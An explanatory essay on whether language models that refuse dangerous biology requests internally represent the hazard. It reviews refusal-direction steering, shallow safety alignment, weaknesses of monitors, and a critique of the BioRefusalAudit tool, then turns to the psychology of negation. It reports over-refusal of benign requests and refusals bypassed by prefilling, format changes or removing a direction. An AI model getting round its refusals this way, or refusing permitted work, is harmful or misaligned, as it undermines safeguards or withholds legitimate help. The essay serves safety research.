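# Does refusing a dangerous request require internally representing the danger?

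## Refusals, hidden states and the two readings of hazard activity

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons. Evaluators usually judge refusals by their text, sending a model dangerous requests and counting how many it declines. Researchers can also record a model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes while producing a reply. These numbers often carry traces of the dangerous subject even when the reply reveals nothing about it, and researchers can interpret these traces in more than one way.

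Suppose a user asks a chat model for help making a pathogen spread more easily, and the model refuses. An auditor examines the model's internal activity while it was writing the refusal and finds patterns usually associated with viruses and biological weapons.

Hazard features that are active during a refusal can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the refusal is superficial because the dangerous knowledge is intact and a change of wording or format might be enough to elicit it. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) scores refusals on roughly this basis and labels a refusal with active hazard features "shallow". On the second reading, the activity is necessary for selective refusal. A model cannot single out requests about pathogens unless something inside it registers that a request is about a pathogen. Otherwise, it could only refuse everything or refuse at random.

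Both readings can be true of the same model, because it may need to represent the pathogen to decline and may also know a great deal about it. The disagreement is over how strongly the auditor's finding indicates dangerous knowledge. If models with and without that knowledge would both show pathogen activity while declining, the auditor cannot tell from the activity which kind of model this is.

### What an auditor can read off a model

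A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The hidden state is the list of numbers, also called activations, that the model computes for a token at a given layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the hidden state for the token "virus" at layer 12 contains 2,304 numbers.

A feature is a pattern in the hidden state that tends to appear with one concept. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, which discusses the AI company Anthropic's search for features in one of its models, lists one labeled "Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons". To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to break each hidden state into features, only a few of which are active out of many. Given the hidden state for "virus" in the refused request, an SAE might return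 one feature for viruses, one for disease and one for requests for instructions.

People or other models label the features afterwards by looking at texts on which each feature is active, and the labels can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a set of preliminary research notes, describes a "bomb" feature that responded more strongly to a username containing "bombay" than to a question about making a bomb. A hidden state can also be divided into features without an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

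A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's hidden states. An auditor could train one on hidden states from a few hundred questions about pathogens and a few hundred about cooking, then run it on new requests. Steering means adding or removing a direction in the hidden state to see how the model's behaviour changes. For a pathogen request, the auditor could remove the direction that represents viruses and check whether the model still refuses.

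Only steering tests what the model does with the information. A probe or an SAE shows that a concept is present in a form that the tool can extract, but the model may not use it. For example, in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small models to complete strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could recover how deeply nested each position was, but removing this depth information from the hidden state did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention to the one matching bracket cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points. However, further interventions suggested that the attention step does use depth when it selects which position to attend to.

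The gap also appears in a full-sized chat model, for a property closer to safety. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to identify the features that a truth probe relied on. They then removed features in groups while Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive, labelled statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to the probe but had little effect on the model's output flipped 6% of the answers, compared with up to 27% for features that mattered to both and 1% for random features.

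Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping some hidden states changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from those states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that linear probes, the usual kind, can miss information that is present in another form. So an auditor who found no pathogen activity could not conclude that the model had failed to represent the pathogen.

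### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests while, by design, leaving in place most of what it learned from its original training text. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. They then use methods that reward the replies people prefer, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The aim is for the model to refuse to help make a pathogen spread more easily but still explain to a nursing student how the same pathogen spreads.

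Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or can no longer use, particular knowledge. It targets the knowledge itself, however a request is worded. A model that had unlearned the relevant virology should do badly on an exam about it, even if no question was phrased as a request for help and the model refused none of them. Whether the knowledge is gone or merely unusable matters for safety, because unusable knowledge may become usable again. A drawback of unlearning is that the model may become unable to answer a nursing student as well as an attacker.

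### The refusal direction

Much of the current work on the internals of refusal starts from one result. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states just after each instruction ended. At each layer and token position they took the average for each group and subtracted:

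*r* = (mean hidden state on harmful requests) − (mean hidden state on harmless requests)

The result *r* is also a list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow pointing from "harmless" to "harmful" in the space of hidden states. The method produced many candidate arrows for each model, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while disturbing other behaviour least.

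They repeated this in 13 open chat models, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing the arrow made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

That is causal evidence, and much stronger than a probe reading, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in subject, in how much harm an answer could do and in whether the model refuses them, and a difference of averages mixes all three. In the yoga example, adding the direction may have made the model assess yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered the wording of a refusal, for which the model then supplied a reason.

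Later work suggests that a single refusal direction is a simplification. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging. They found several directions that work independently of one another, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests and of requests that treat the model as a person. Many of these directions were far from parallel, but steering along any of them had much the same effect of increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

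A model may also decline because it lacks the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared such refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. For instance, a request for a phone number might name an invented person or a real one whose privacy is at stake. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were closely aligned, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical, and they differed mainly in later layers. An auditor who sees refusal-related activity can therefore infer that the model is declining, but can infer little about why from the part the two kinds share.

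### How far into the reply refusal training reaches

Much of the support for reading refusal as a thin cover comes from the claim that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then started the replies of the base model, which had no safety training, with a refusal phrase. This alone cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

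Qi and colleagues also compared the base and chat models' next-token predictions along harmful answers. The predictions differed most at the beginning and much less further in. Once a reply was some way into harmful text, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals refuse at once and hardly ever halfway through a harmful answer, so the model is rarely trained to stop late.

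This is good evidence that refusals in those models were fragile. It is less clear how far the finding generalises, because the depth of the effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100 of the reply. The claim is also about output, and a model's internal signal of harm may not fade at the same rate. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart from the model's hidden states as the reply went on, though mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn.

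### Four meanings of "representing the danger"

The auditor in the opening case found that the model "represents the danger" while it refuses. That phrase covers at least four different things.

| Term | What it is | In the pathogen case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard topic | What the request is about, whether or not the request is harmful | The request concerns a pathogen |
| Harm judgement | The model's internal assessment that answering could cause harm | Helping the pathogen to spread could hurt people |
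| Refusal signal | The internal state that makes the model produce a refusal | A push towards an opening such as "I cannot" |
| Answer content | The dangerous information that would fulfil the request | The method for making the pathogen spread more easily |

A model can represent a topic without judging it harmful. The nursing student's question is about the same pathogen as the refused request, so many of the same features would probably respond to it. Anthropic reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for bombs was more active on the question "How do I detect a bomb?", which the model answered, than on a prompt that it refused. The pathogen features in the opening case could well represent only the topic of the conversation too.

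Harm judgement and refusal signal are harder to distinguish because they nearly always occur together in a well-trained model, but one can occur without the other. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes models that refuse requests they internally class as harmless, as a model might do with the nursing student. Steering along a harmfulness direction changed the models' answers on whether a request could cause harm, while steering along the refusal direction mostly did not.

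An auditor should not assume, though, that a readable signal is a judgement of harm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a model built to flag unsafe requests, on a set of harmful requests and found that it normally caught 26% of them. Steering its hidden states along a direction for blunt wording raised that to 91%, and steering along a similar direction derived entirely from harmless prompts raised it to 70%. The test covered only one monitor and one intervention, but much of what looked like an assessment of harm in that monitor was a response to phrasing.

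The thin-cover reading is about answer content, which is the hardest of the four to establish from feature activity. A model can represent the right answer even when it fails to give it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) describes 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly until the researchers added a statement of harmful intent, which reduced its accuracy to 48.1%. A feature that marks correct answers still favoured the right option in about 93% of cases. But the prompt contained both options, so the model only had to recognise the right one. In the pathogen case, the user wants a method that isn't in the request, so the model would have to produce it from what it has learned. A model that had never learned any such method could still register the topic, assess the request as harmful and refuse it, and the auditor would find the same pathogen features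 active.

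## Scoring a refusal by whether hazard features fall silent

BioRefusalAudit, a tool that compares a model's reply with the features that were active while the model wrote it, is the most explicit test of the thin-cover reading. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, built it in one weekend at an April 2026 hackathon, using small models and consumer hardware. He published the results in May and described them as preliminary.

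The audit builds on the claim by Qi and colleagues that refusal training is shallow. DeLeeuw describes a model whose refusal is only superficial as "potentially one framing shift from compliance". Counting refusals would not identify such a model, but feature activity might, from a single reply and without anyone reading the user's prompt. A hospital, for instance, could check a clinical assistant without seeing what its staff had typed. This works only if active hazard features indicate a weak refusal, which the audit assumes.

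### How the audit scores a reply

The original test set has 75 prompts in three tiers: 23 on benign biology, 30 on dual-use biology (research that could serve both medicine and weapons) and 22 that DeLeeuw calls hazard-adjacent. Each tier mixes direct questions with educational, role-play and obfuscated framings. Even the hazard-adjacent prompts are fairly mild, because DeLeeuw wanted prompts that a lecturer could say aloud in a university biology class. One example is a question about how the characteristics of airborne pathogens affect public-health planning.

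The model answers each prompt, and the audit records its hidden states at a layer about halfway through the model. An SAE turns these into features. The audit averages each feature over the reply's tokens, then condenses the features into five categories: biological content, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging, and features that correlate with deception. This gives five numbers, *f*, that add up to 1. For a reply with *f* = (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0), biological content is the most active category and the deception category is inactive.

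A panel of judges (a pattern-matching script and two commercial language models) separately labels the text of the reply. Their votes produce a second list, *s*, with one weight each for refusal, compliance, partial answer, hedge and evasion. A clear refusal would have *s* = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

It would make no sense to compare *f* and *s* directly, since the first number in *f* concerns biology and the first in *s* concerns refusing. A table of 25 numbers, *T*, connects them. Each row of *T* holds the internal state that the audit expects to see with one kind of reply, and *T*ᵀ*s* (*T* turned on its side and multiplied by *s*) blends those rows according to the judges' weights. For a clear refusal, *T*ᵀ*s* is simply the row for refusals. The score is then

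*D* = 1 − cos(*f*, *T*ᵀ*s*)

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. It is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular. *D* is therefore 0 when the recorded state matches the expected one and rises as they diverge, up to a theoretical maximum of 2.

DeLeeuw defines a deep refusal as one with a low *D*, in which refusal features are active and hazard features are suppressed. A shallow refusal has a high *D*, because hazard features are active alongside the refusal features. One of the audit's flags marks refusals with active hazard features, and another marks compliant replies with active refusal features. DeLeeuw does not say how active the features must be to raise either flag.

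None of the five categories measures answer content. The closest, hazard vocabulary, covers the topic of the hazard, so the audit in effect requires a model to stop representing that topic while explaining that it won't discuss it.

### Which refusals the audit flagged

Gemma 2 2B, the model DeLeeuw examined most closely, refused none of the original 75 prompts, so there were no refusals to classify as deep or shallow. It hedged on all 22 hazard-adjacent prompts. DeLeeuw attributed this behavior to the wording, since many of the prompts read like category headings instead of questions. In a follow-up with 100 explicit prompts per tier, the model refused 67 of the 100 hazard prompts and answered the other 33. The audit found active hazard features in 39 of the 67 refusals (58%).

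DeLeeuw works out that percentage only for the hazard tier, but the published counts allow the same calculation for the others.

| Tier (100 prompts each) | Refused | Refusals with active hazard features | Answered | Answers with active refusal features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 16 | 5 (31%) | 84 | 82 (98%) |
| Dual-use | 24 | 19 (79%) | 76 | 76 (100%) |
| Hazard | 67 | 39 (58%) | 33 | 33 (100%) |

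The percentages assume that the audit raised each flag only on the kind of reply that flag is meant for. DeLeeuw says this still needs to be confirmed for the dual-use answers.

The number of flagged refusals per 100 prompts rises from 5 for benign prompts to 19 for dual-use prompts and 39 for hazardous ones. Much of that rise comes from the model refusing more often in the higher tiers. Among refusals, the share with active hazard features is highest for dual-use prompts and lower for hazardous ones. These shares are rough, since the two lower tiers contain only 16 and 24 refusals, but they do not follow the pattern one would expect if the flag measured how much dangerous knowledge lay behind a refusal. The five flagged refusals of benign prompts are also hard to explain under that interpretation, because a benign question has no dangerous answer to withhold.

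### From active features to a weak refusal

One explanation for the uneven pattern is how DeLeeuw chose the features. DeLeeuw compared feature activity on high-tier and low-tier prompts and kept the features with the largest Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. This selects for anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, not only hazard. DeLeeuw looked up the chosen features on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features, and found that many encode generic technical and governance vocabulary. Dual-use prompts may be especially rich in such vocabulary, since one of DeLeeuw's examples asks for a briefing for a fictional biosafety committee.

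The same statistic has misled researchers elsewhere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used Cohen's *d* to pick the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For 248 of the remaining features, another language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature would not activate. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

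A feature that responds to a few words might still be a reasonable detector of a hazard topic, which helps DeLeeuw. People can reason in almost any words, but a discussion of pathogens nearly always contains words about pathogens. However, the feature's activation would be much weaker evidence that the model was close to giving a dangerous answer.

If the features respond to words, the wording of the refusal also affects the score. The audit averages over the tokens that the model generates, which in a refusal are the refusal itself. "I can't help make this virus spread more easily" could score as shallow because it mentions a virus and its spread. "I can't help with that" mentions no hazard, so it could score as deep even if the model had reached the same decision in the same way.

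Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, offer some evidence that SAE features follow the text in this way. They trained small classifiers on SAE features from two Gemma 3 models to label each token with one of seven topics, such as healthcare or customer service. On replies the models wrote themselves, the better classifiers labeled 90% to 98% of tokens with a topic the user had asked about. They also cut one topic out of a set of prepared replies while leaving the request for it in the prompt. The classifiers then assigned that topic to only 1% to 4% of the reply's tokens on average, so the labels depended mostly on the reply, not the request. However, Mallagundla and Patel did not test refusals, and a classifier that must choose one topic per token could miss a weaker trace of the request.

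DeLeeuw did not compare refusals that name the hazard with refusals that don't, but the breakdown by framing is slight evidence that naming it raises *D*. Among the explicit hazard prompts, *D* was highest for educational framings (0.733) and lowest for obfuscated ones (0.698). Obfuscated prompts probably lead to fewer plain hazard words in the reply, which would lower *D*. But the gap is small, each group had only 23 to 27 prompts, and the averages include replies in which the model complied.

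The scores also depend on how *T* is fitted. For the main results, DeLeeuw fitted *T* to the same 75 prompts that the audit then scored. Average *D* was 0.467 for benign prompts and 0.669 for hazard-adjacent ones (Cohen's *d* = 1.29). When DeLeeuw calibrated on separate prompts with different framings, benign prompts scored higher instead (*d* = −0.967). Even two versions of *T* that preserved the original order gave different averages for the same hazard-adjacent prompts, 0.669 and 0.760. DeLeeuw reports the reversal, presents the main scores as a proof of concept and warns readers not to compare *D* across tables. The 58% figure may be less affected, because the flag seems to compare the label with feature activity directly.

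These objections would be much weaker if flagged refusals were easier to overturn, but nobody has shown that they are. DeLeeuw did not report whether rewording overturned the 39 flagged refusals more often than the 28 unflagged ones, the comparison needed to validate the flag.

DeLeeuw's evidence of fragility concerns whole models. Gemma 4 E2B, a newer small model, refused 65 of 75 prompts in its standard chat format and none without it. A developer should want to know about such a serious weakness, but behavioural testing alone is enough to find it. DeLeeuw also reports that refusals in both Gemma models collapsed to 0% when replies were limited to 80 tokens. For Gemma 2 this is not really a collapse, because the model also refused none of the 75 prompts at 200 tokens, according to DeLeeuw's online dashboard, *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* (2026).

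### The gap between refusal and compliance in Gemma 4

In Gemma 4, *D* averaged 0.896 for the 59 replies in which the model complied and 0.249 for the 16 in which it refused. The standard deviations were 0.001 and 0.004, so the two groups did not come close to overlapping. DeLeeuw calls this the cleanest indication that *D* can distinguish compliance from refusal using the model's activations.

However, *D* does not depend on activations alone. The judges' label is one of its inputs, so relabelling a reply changes the score even if nothing inside the model has changed. A version with two categories makes this easy to see. Suppose that the internal state is always *f* = (0.6, 0.8), and that the predicted state is (1, 0) for a refusal and (0, 1) for compliance. Since *f* and both predictions have length 1, each cosine is just the matching number in *f*:

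*D* for a refusal = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

*D* for compliance = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

The scores differ and never overlap, yet the model's internal state is identical in every case.

The same mechanism could produce the entire Gemma 4 gap. The reported averages correspond to cosines of 0.751 for refusal and 0.104 for compliance. DeLeeuw calls the *T* used here an "identity-biased permutation", which suggests that it pairs each label mainly with one feature category. If the pairing were exact, a single internal state of length 1 would fit both results. It would have a component of 0.751 in the category paired with refusal, 0.104 in the one paired with compliance, and a remainder of length about 0.65 spread over the other three.

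The tiny spreads are further evidence of this. The prompts ranged from ordinary biology to hazard-adjacent topics. If feature activity had varied much between them, *D* should have varied among replies with the same label. In Gemma 2, the standard deviation within the benign tier alone was 0.190. A spread of 0.001 across 59 replies suggests that the five category scores hardly varied.

This does not prove that the internal state was the same for refusals and compliant replies. The published averages are also consistent with Gemma 4 having one very stable state when refusing and another when complying. Settling the question would require comparing *f* between the two groups directly, leaving the label out. DeLeeuw regards the separation as real structure in the model's activations, but the published figures don't establish that.

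DeLeeuw also describes problems with the SAE behind this result. No public SAE for Gemma 4 was available that weekend, so DeLeeuw trained one in about 35 minutes. Part of the training was meant to separate hazardous from benign text, but with only 22 prompts to learn from, that part had collapsed by about step 1,500 of 2,000. DeLeeuw says nobody has validated the SAE as a hazard detector. Rechecking the result should now be easier, because Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* (2026) lists an SAE released in June 2026 for the layer DeLeeuw used.

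Taken at face value, however, the scores conflict with the model's behaviour. Gemma 4's average of 0.249 is low, which means its refusals are deep by the audit's definition. Yet without standard chat formatting its refusals disappeared entirely, which is the kind of weakness DeLeeuw set out to detect. Gemma 4 is the only model with both a clear score and a clear failure, and the score did not predict the failure. The scored run may not contain the same refusals, though, since it has 16 where the formatting test has 65, and DeLeeuw does not explain the difference.

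The Gemma 2 results support the audit somewhat better. With explicit prompts, the model answered similar shares of the benign tier (84%) and the dual-use tier (76%), but average *D* was 0.473 for the benign tier and 0.675 for the dual-use tier. The labels can't easily explain a gap that large, so something inside the model probably differed between the tiers. Vocabulary could still plausibly explain that difference, because DeLeeuw had picked the features for responding differently to higher-tier prompts.

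A bug had caused the judges to label 29 of the 75 Gemma 2 replies as refusals. DeLeeuw corrected the labels and reports that the *D* values did not change. Since *D* is calculated partly from the label, this suggests that the original scores are still based on the old labels.

### Biology, legality and hazard

The features in the refusal category have a similar problem to the hazard features. They were active in 82 of the 100 replies to benign prompts, although the model answered 84 of those prompts. Across all three tiers, they were active in nearly every answer the model gave. A feature that is active whether or not the model refuses cannot show that it is refusing, so almost any reply about biology may satisfy the "refusal features active" half of the definition of a deep refusal.

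DeLeeuw reaches much the same conclusion, suggesting that the supposed refusal circuit may be detecting biology. An intervention test on the original 75 prompts supports this. *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* reports that the circuit met DeLeeuw's criterion on 87% of benign prompts and 73% of hazard-adjacent ones, the reverse of the pattern expected from a hazard detector. The largest internal effect came on a harmless role-play prompt about classifying organisms, and the model's visible behaviour did not change.

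DeLeeuw also asked whether refusals correlate more closely with illegality than with danger. Psilocybin, the active compound in some hallucinogenic mushrooms, is illegal under US federal law but has low toxicity, and the FDA has given it a status that speeds its development as a treatment for depression. Gemma 2 refused 25% of requests about growing it at one reply length and 50% at another, compared with 0% of the hazard-adjacent biology prompts. The model was more willing to discuss growing cannabis, which was in the same legal category, so legal status can't fully explain the refusals.

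The samples are too small to show much. Each cell has three or four prompts, so a 25% refusal rate is one refusal out of four. The paper gives a cannabis refusal rate of 0%, while *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* gives an average of 12.5% over two runs. DeLeeuw treats these results as pilot findings, though a repeat with 27 prompts gave results in the same direction.

The comparison with hazardous biology is also flawed because the 0% refusal rate comes from prompts worded like category headings, on which Gemma 2 hedged every time. It refused 67% of explicit hazard prompts, a higher rate than for growing psilocybin in any run. By contrast, Llama 3.2 1B refused none of the requests about psilocybin's pharmacology or cultivation but 91% of the hazard-adjacent prompts. DeLeeuw recorded only the replies in these runs, not feature activity, so they can't show whether a model represents illegal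 and dangerous subjects in the same way internally.

A larger test, which also looked only at behaviour, provides better evidence that refusals in biology follow wording. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a biosecurity hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a LatchBio company blog post about the project, attributes part of the disruption to legitimate research to safeguards that respond to the surface language of a request. A model may refuse a task because of its keywords and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. An audit that looks for hazard vocabulary could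 likewise flag a sound refusal because it names a pathogen and find nothing unusual in a reply about an unnamed hazard.

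## How people understand a sentence that denies something

In the audit, DeLeeuw expects a model to stop representing a subject that it declines to discuss. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people for more than fifty years, using denials instead of refusals. "The door is not open" describes a closed door, but its only word about the door's position is "open". The open door is the negated content, meaning the state that the sentence denies, and the closed door is the actual state. Psychologists disagree about whether a reader has to think of the open door before thinking of the closed one.

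### "Not" as a tag on a proposition

In the 1960s and 1970s, most researchers studied negation by asking people to check sentences against pictures. Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for running experiments, still distributes a version of the task. A star and a plus sign appear on a screen, one above the other, with a sentence such as "Star is not above plus". The participant presses one key for true and another for false.

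People take longer over negative sentences than affirmative ones and make more errors on them. They confirm true affirmative sentences faster than they reject false ones, but in most studies they rejected false negative sentences faster than they confirmed true ones. For example, when a star was above a plus, people took longer to confirm "The plus is not above the star" than to reject "The star is not above the plus".

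Clark and Chase (1972) and Carpenter and Just (1975) explained these times with closely related models. In both, the reader stores a sentence as a proposition, a statement in a language-like mental code. "The plus is not above the star" becomes

not (above (plus, star))

The reader represents a negative sentence as the proposition that the affirmative sentence would produce, with "not" attached outside it. The reader encodes the picture in the same format, such as above(star, plus) for a star above a plus, and compares the two codes part by part. The answer starts as "true" and flips whenever the reader finds a mismatch. Each flip takes time, and a negative sentence also takes longer to encode.

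Suppose that the simplest sentence takes time *t*, that every mismatch adds *m* and that a negative sentence adds *n*. With the star above the plus, the model then gives these times:

| Sentence | Mismatches | Answer | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The star is above the plus | None | True | *t* |
| The plus is above the star | Order of the objects | False | *t* + *m* |
| The star is not above the plus | The "not" tag | False | *t* + *n* + *m* |
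| The plus is not above the star | Both | True | *t* + *n* + 2*m* |

Readers take longest to verify true negative sentences because they have to change their answer to "false" and then back to "true". Throughout, they hold the whole proposition that the plus is above the star, tagged as false. They don't have to picture anything, or even work out that the star must be on top.

Contrary to the model's prediction, people in some studies were faster on true negatives than on false ones, as if they had already rewritten "The plus is not above the star" as "The star is above the plus". MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, fitted the model to the response times of 70 students and found two groups. The students who were faster on true negatives had higher spatial ability, but the groups did not differ in verbal ability.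 Timing also seemed to matter, since Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, found that people encoded a sentence verbally when the picture appeared with it and pictorially when the picture came later.

The task itself also drew criticism. In *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension*, Tanenhaus, Carroll and Bever (1976) argued that the models describe, at best, how people check a sentence they have already understood. If so, the slow responses to true negatives might be good evidence about checking but very weak evidence about how people process "not" as they read.

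### The two-step simulation hypothesis

Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan (2005), in *Effects of Negation, Truth Value, and Delay on Picture Recognition*, proposed an explanation that does not depend on checking. It assumes that people understand a description by mentally simulating it, with much the same systems they use to perceive and act. Someone who reads "The door is open" therefore pictures something like an open door. But a simulation has no equivalent of the word "not", just as a photograph can show a closed door but can't show a door as not open.

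According to the two-step simulation hypothesis, a reader first simulates the negated content, keeping it separate from their simulation of the world the text describes, and then shifts attention to the actual state. For "Sam is not wearing a hat", the reader simulates Sam with a hat and, separately, Sam without one. The difference between the two simulations captures the negation and preserves the fact that the sentence was about a hat, not glasses.

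Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan later gave a reason why readers would take the seemingly roundabout step of first picturing what a sentence denies. If readers converted "not open" straight into "closed", both phrases would leave them with the same thing in mind, and a speaker would have no reason to choose "not open", which is harder to understand. "Fred noticed that the door was not open" suggests that Fred wanted it open. A reader who has pictured the open door is ready for a next sentence in which Fred opens it.

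In the 2005 experiment, 124 students in Berlin read sentences such as "The lion is not above the mouse" and then saw a picture of two objects, one above the other. They had to decide whether the sentence had mentioned both objects, so they could ignore the arrangement. The answer was always yes in the trials analyzed, but the arrangement still affected their speed. When the picture appeared at once, they took 1,454 milliseconds if it showed the arrangement the sentence denied and 1,504 if it showed the opposite one. When the picture appeared after a delay of 1,500 milliseconds, the difference disappeared (1,382 and 1,370).

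People were therefore sensitive to the negated content even when nobody had asked them to judge whether the sentence was true. Kaup and colleagues conceded that a propositional theory could explain these results with extra assumptions. For instance, people who read "above" might scan the picture from top to bottom and respond faster when they see the objects in the order the sentence mentions them.

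### The eagle and the door

A scanning strategy cannot explain results from pictures of a single object. In *Experiential simulations of negated text information*, Kaup, Yaxley and colleagues (2006) had 40 students in Florida read sentences such as "There was no eagle in the sky" or "There was no eagle in the nest". The students pressed a key when they had understood the sentence, and 250 milliseconds later they saw an eagle with its wings either outstretched or folded. They then judged whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object. The correct answer was yes for either wing position, and no sentence referred to wings.

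Students responded to pictures faster when the object's shape matched the negated content (811 milliseconds on average against 889), and they made fewer errors (1.6% against 3.9%). For example, an eagle in flight matches the negated content of "no eagle in the sky", and an eagle with folded wings matches that of "no eagle in the nest". The students answered questions about negative sentences as accurately as questions about affirmative ones (80% and 77%), so they had not simply overlooked the word "no".

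One objection is that "There was no eagle in the sky" gives a reader hardly anything to picture except an eagle in the sky. A second experiment, with 64 students, therefore added sentences such as "The eagle was not in the sky", which imply that the eagle is somewhere else. Students still responded faster to matching pictures, by 50 milliseconds for the new sentences and 29 for the original kind.

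These results are good evidence that the negated content was available a quarter of a second after people finished reading, but weaker evidence that people needed it to understand the "no". The words "eagle" and "sky" may bring a flying eagle to mind in almost any sentence, and the experiments did not test sentences that used both words without describing an eagle in the sky.

The eagle experiments also could not show the second step, because a reader who learns that the eagle is not in the sky still doesn't know where it is. Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan (2006), in *Processing negated sentences with contradictory predicates*, used sentences that leave only one possibility, since a door that is not open must be closed. They tested 112 students in Berlin on 40 such sentences in German, each with two possible pictures, such as an open door and a closed one. The students read at their own pace and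 then named the pictured object aloud as fast as they could. Half saw the picture after 750 milliseconds and half after 1,500.

| Delay | Sentence | Picture of the actual state | Picture of the other state | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 750 ms | Affirmative | 619 ms | 642 ms | 23 ms |
| 750 ms | Negative | 643 ms | 648 ms | 5 ms |
| 1,500 ms | Affirmative | 624 ms | 626 ms | 2 ms |
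| 1,500 ms | Negative | 611 ms | 634 ms | 23 ms |

Students read "The door was not open", which negates the idea of an open door. After 1,500 milliseconds, they named a picture of a closed door faster than one of an open door. At 750 milliseconds they showed no reliable preference. Kaup and colleagues suggest that at the shorter delay some readers were still thinking of the open door on some trials and had already moved on to the closed door on others. After affirmative sentences, the advantage for the described state came early and was gone by 1,500 milliseconds, perhaps because those sentences are easier and readers had already finished processing them.

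The open-door study supports the second step better than the first. People did not name the open door faster after reading "not open" at either delay, so the evidence that they thought of it first comes from the other experiments, which used different sentences and shorter delays. The differences are also small, and the argument depends on their pattern changing with both delay and sentence type. That interaction was significant when the researchers averaged by sentence but just missed the usual threshold when they averaged by participant (p = 0.057). Researchers run both analyses because a real effect should hold for new people and new sentences.

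### The question behind the denial

Tian, Breheny and Ferguson (2010), in *Why We Simulate Negated Information*, accept that people often simulate what a sentence negates, but argue that they don't have to in order to understand it. On their account, readers work out what a sentence means and, at the same time, what question it is meant to answer. Without context, "Mike didn't iron his shirt" sounds like an answer to "Did Mike iron his shirt?", because people rarely deny something that nobody would have expected. Readers infer this question, which brings the ironed shirt to mind.

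Tian and colleagues separated the question from the negation by using cleft sentences, which split one statement into two clauses. "It was Mike who didn't iron his shirt" takes for granted that someone left a shirt unironed and answers the question of who it was. Because that question is already negative, readers should think of a crumpled shirt. But if they have to simulate the negated content to understand "didn't", they should think of an ironed shirt first in cleft and simple negative sentences alike.

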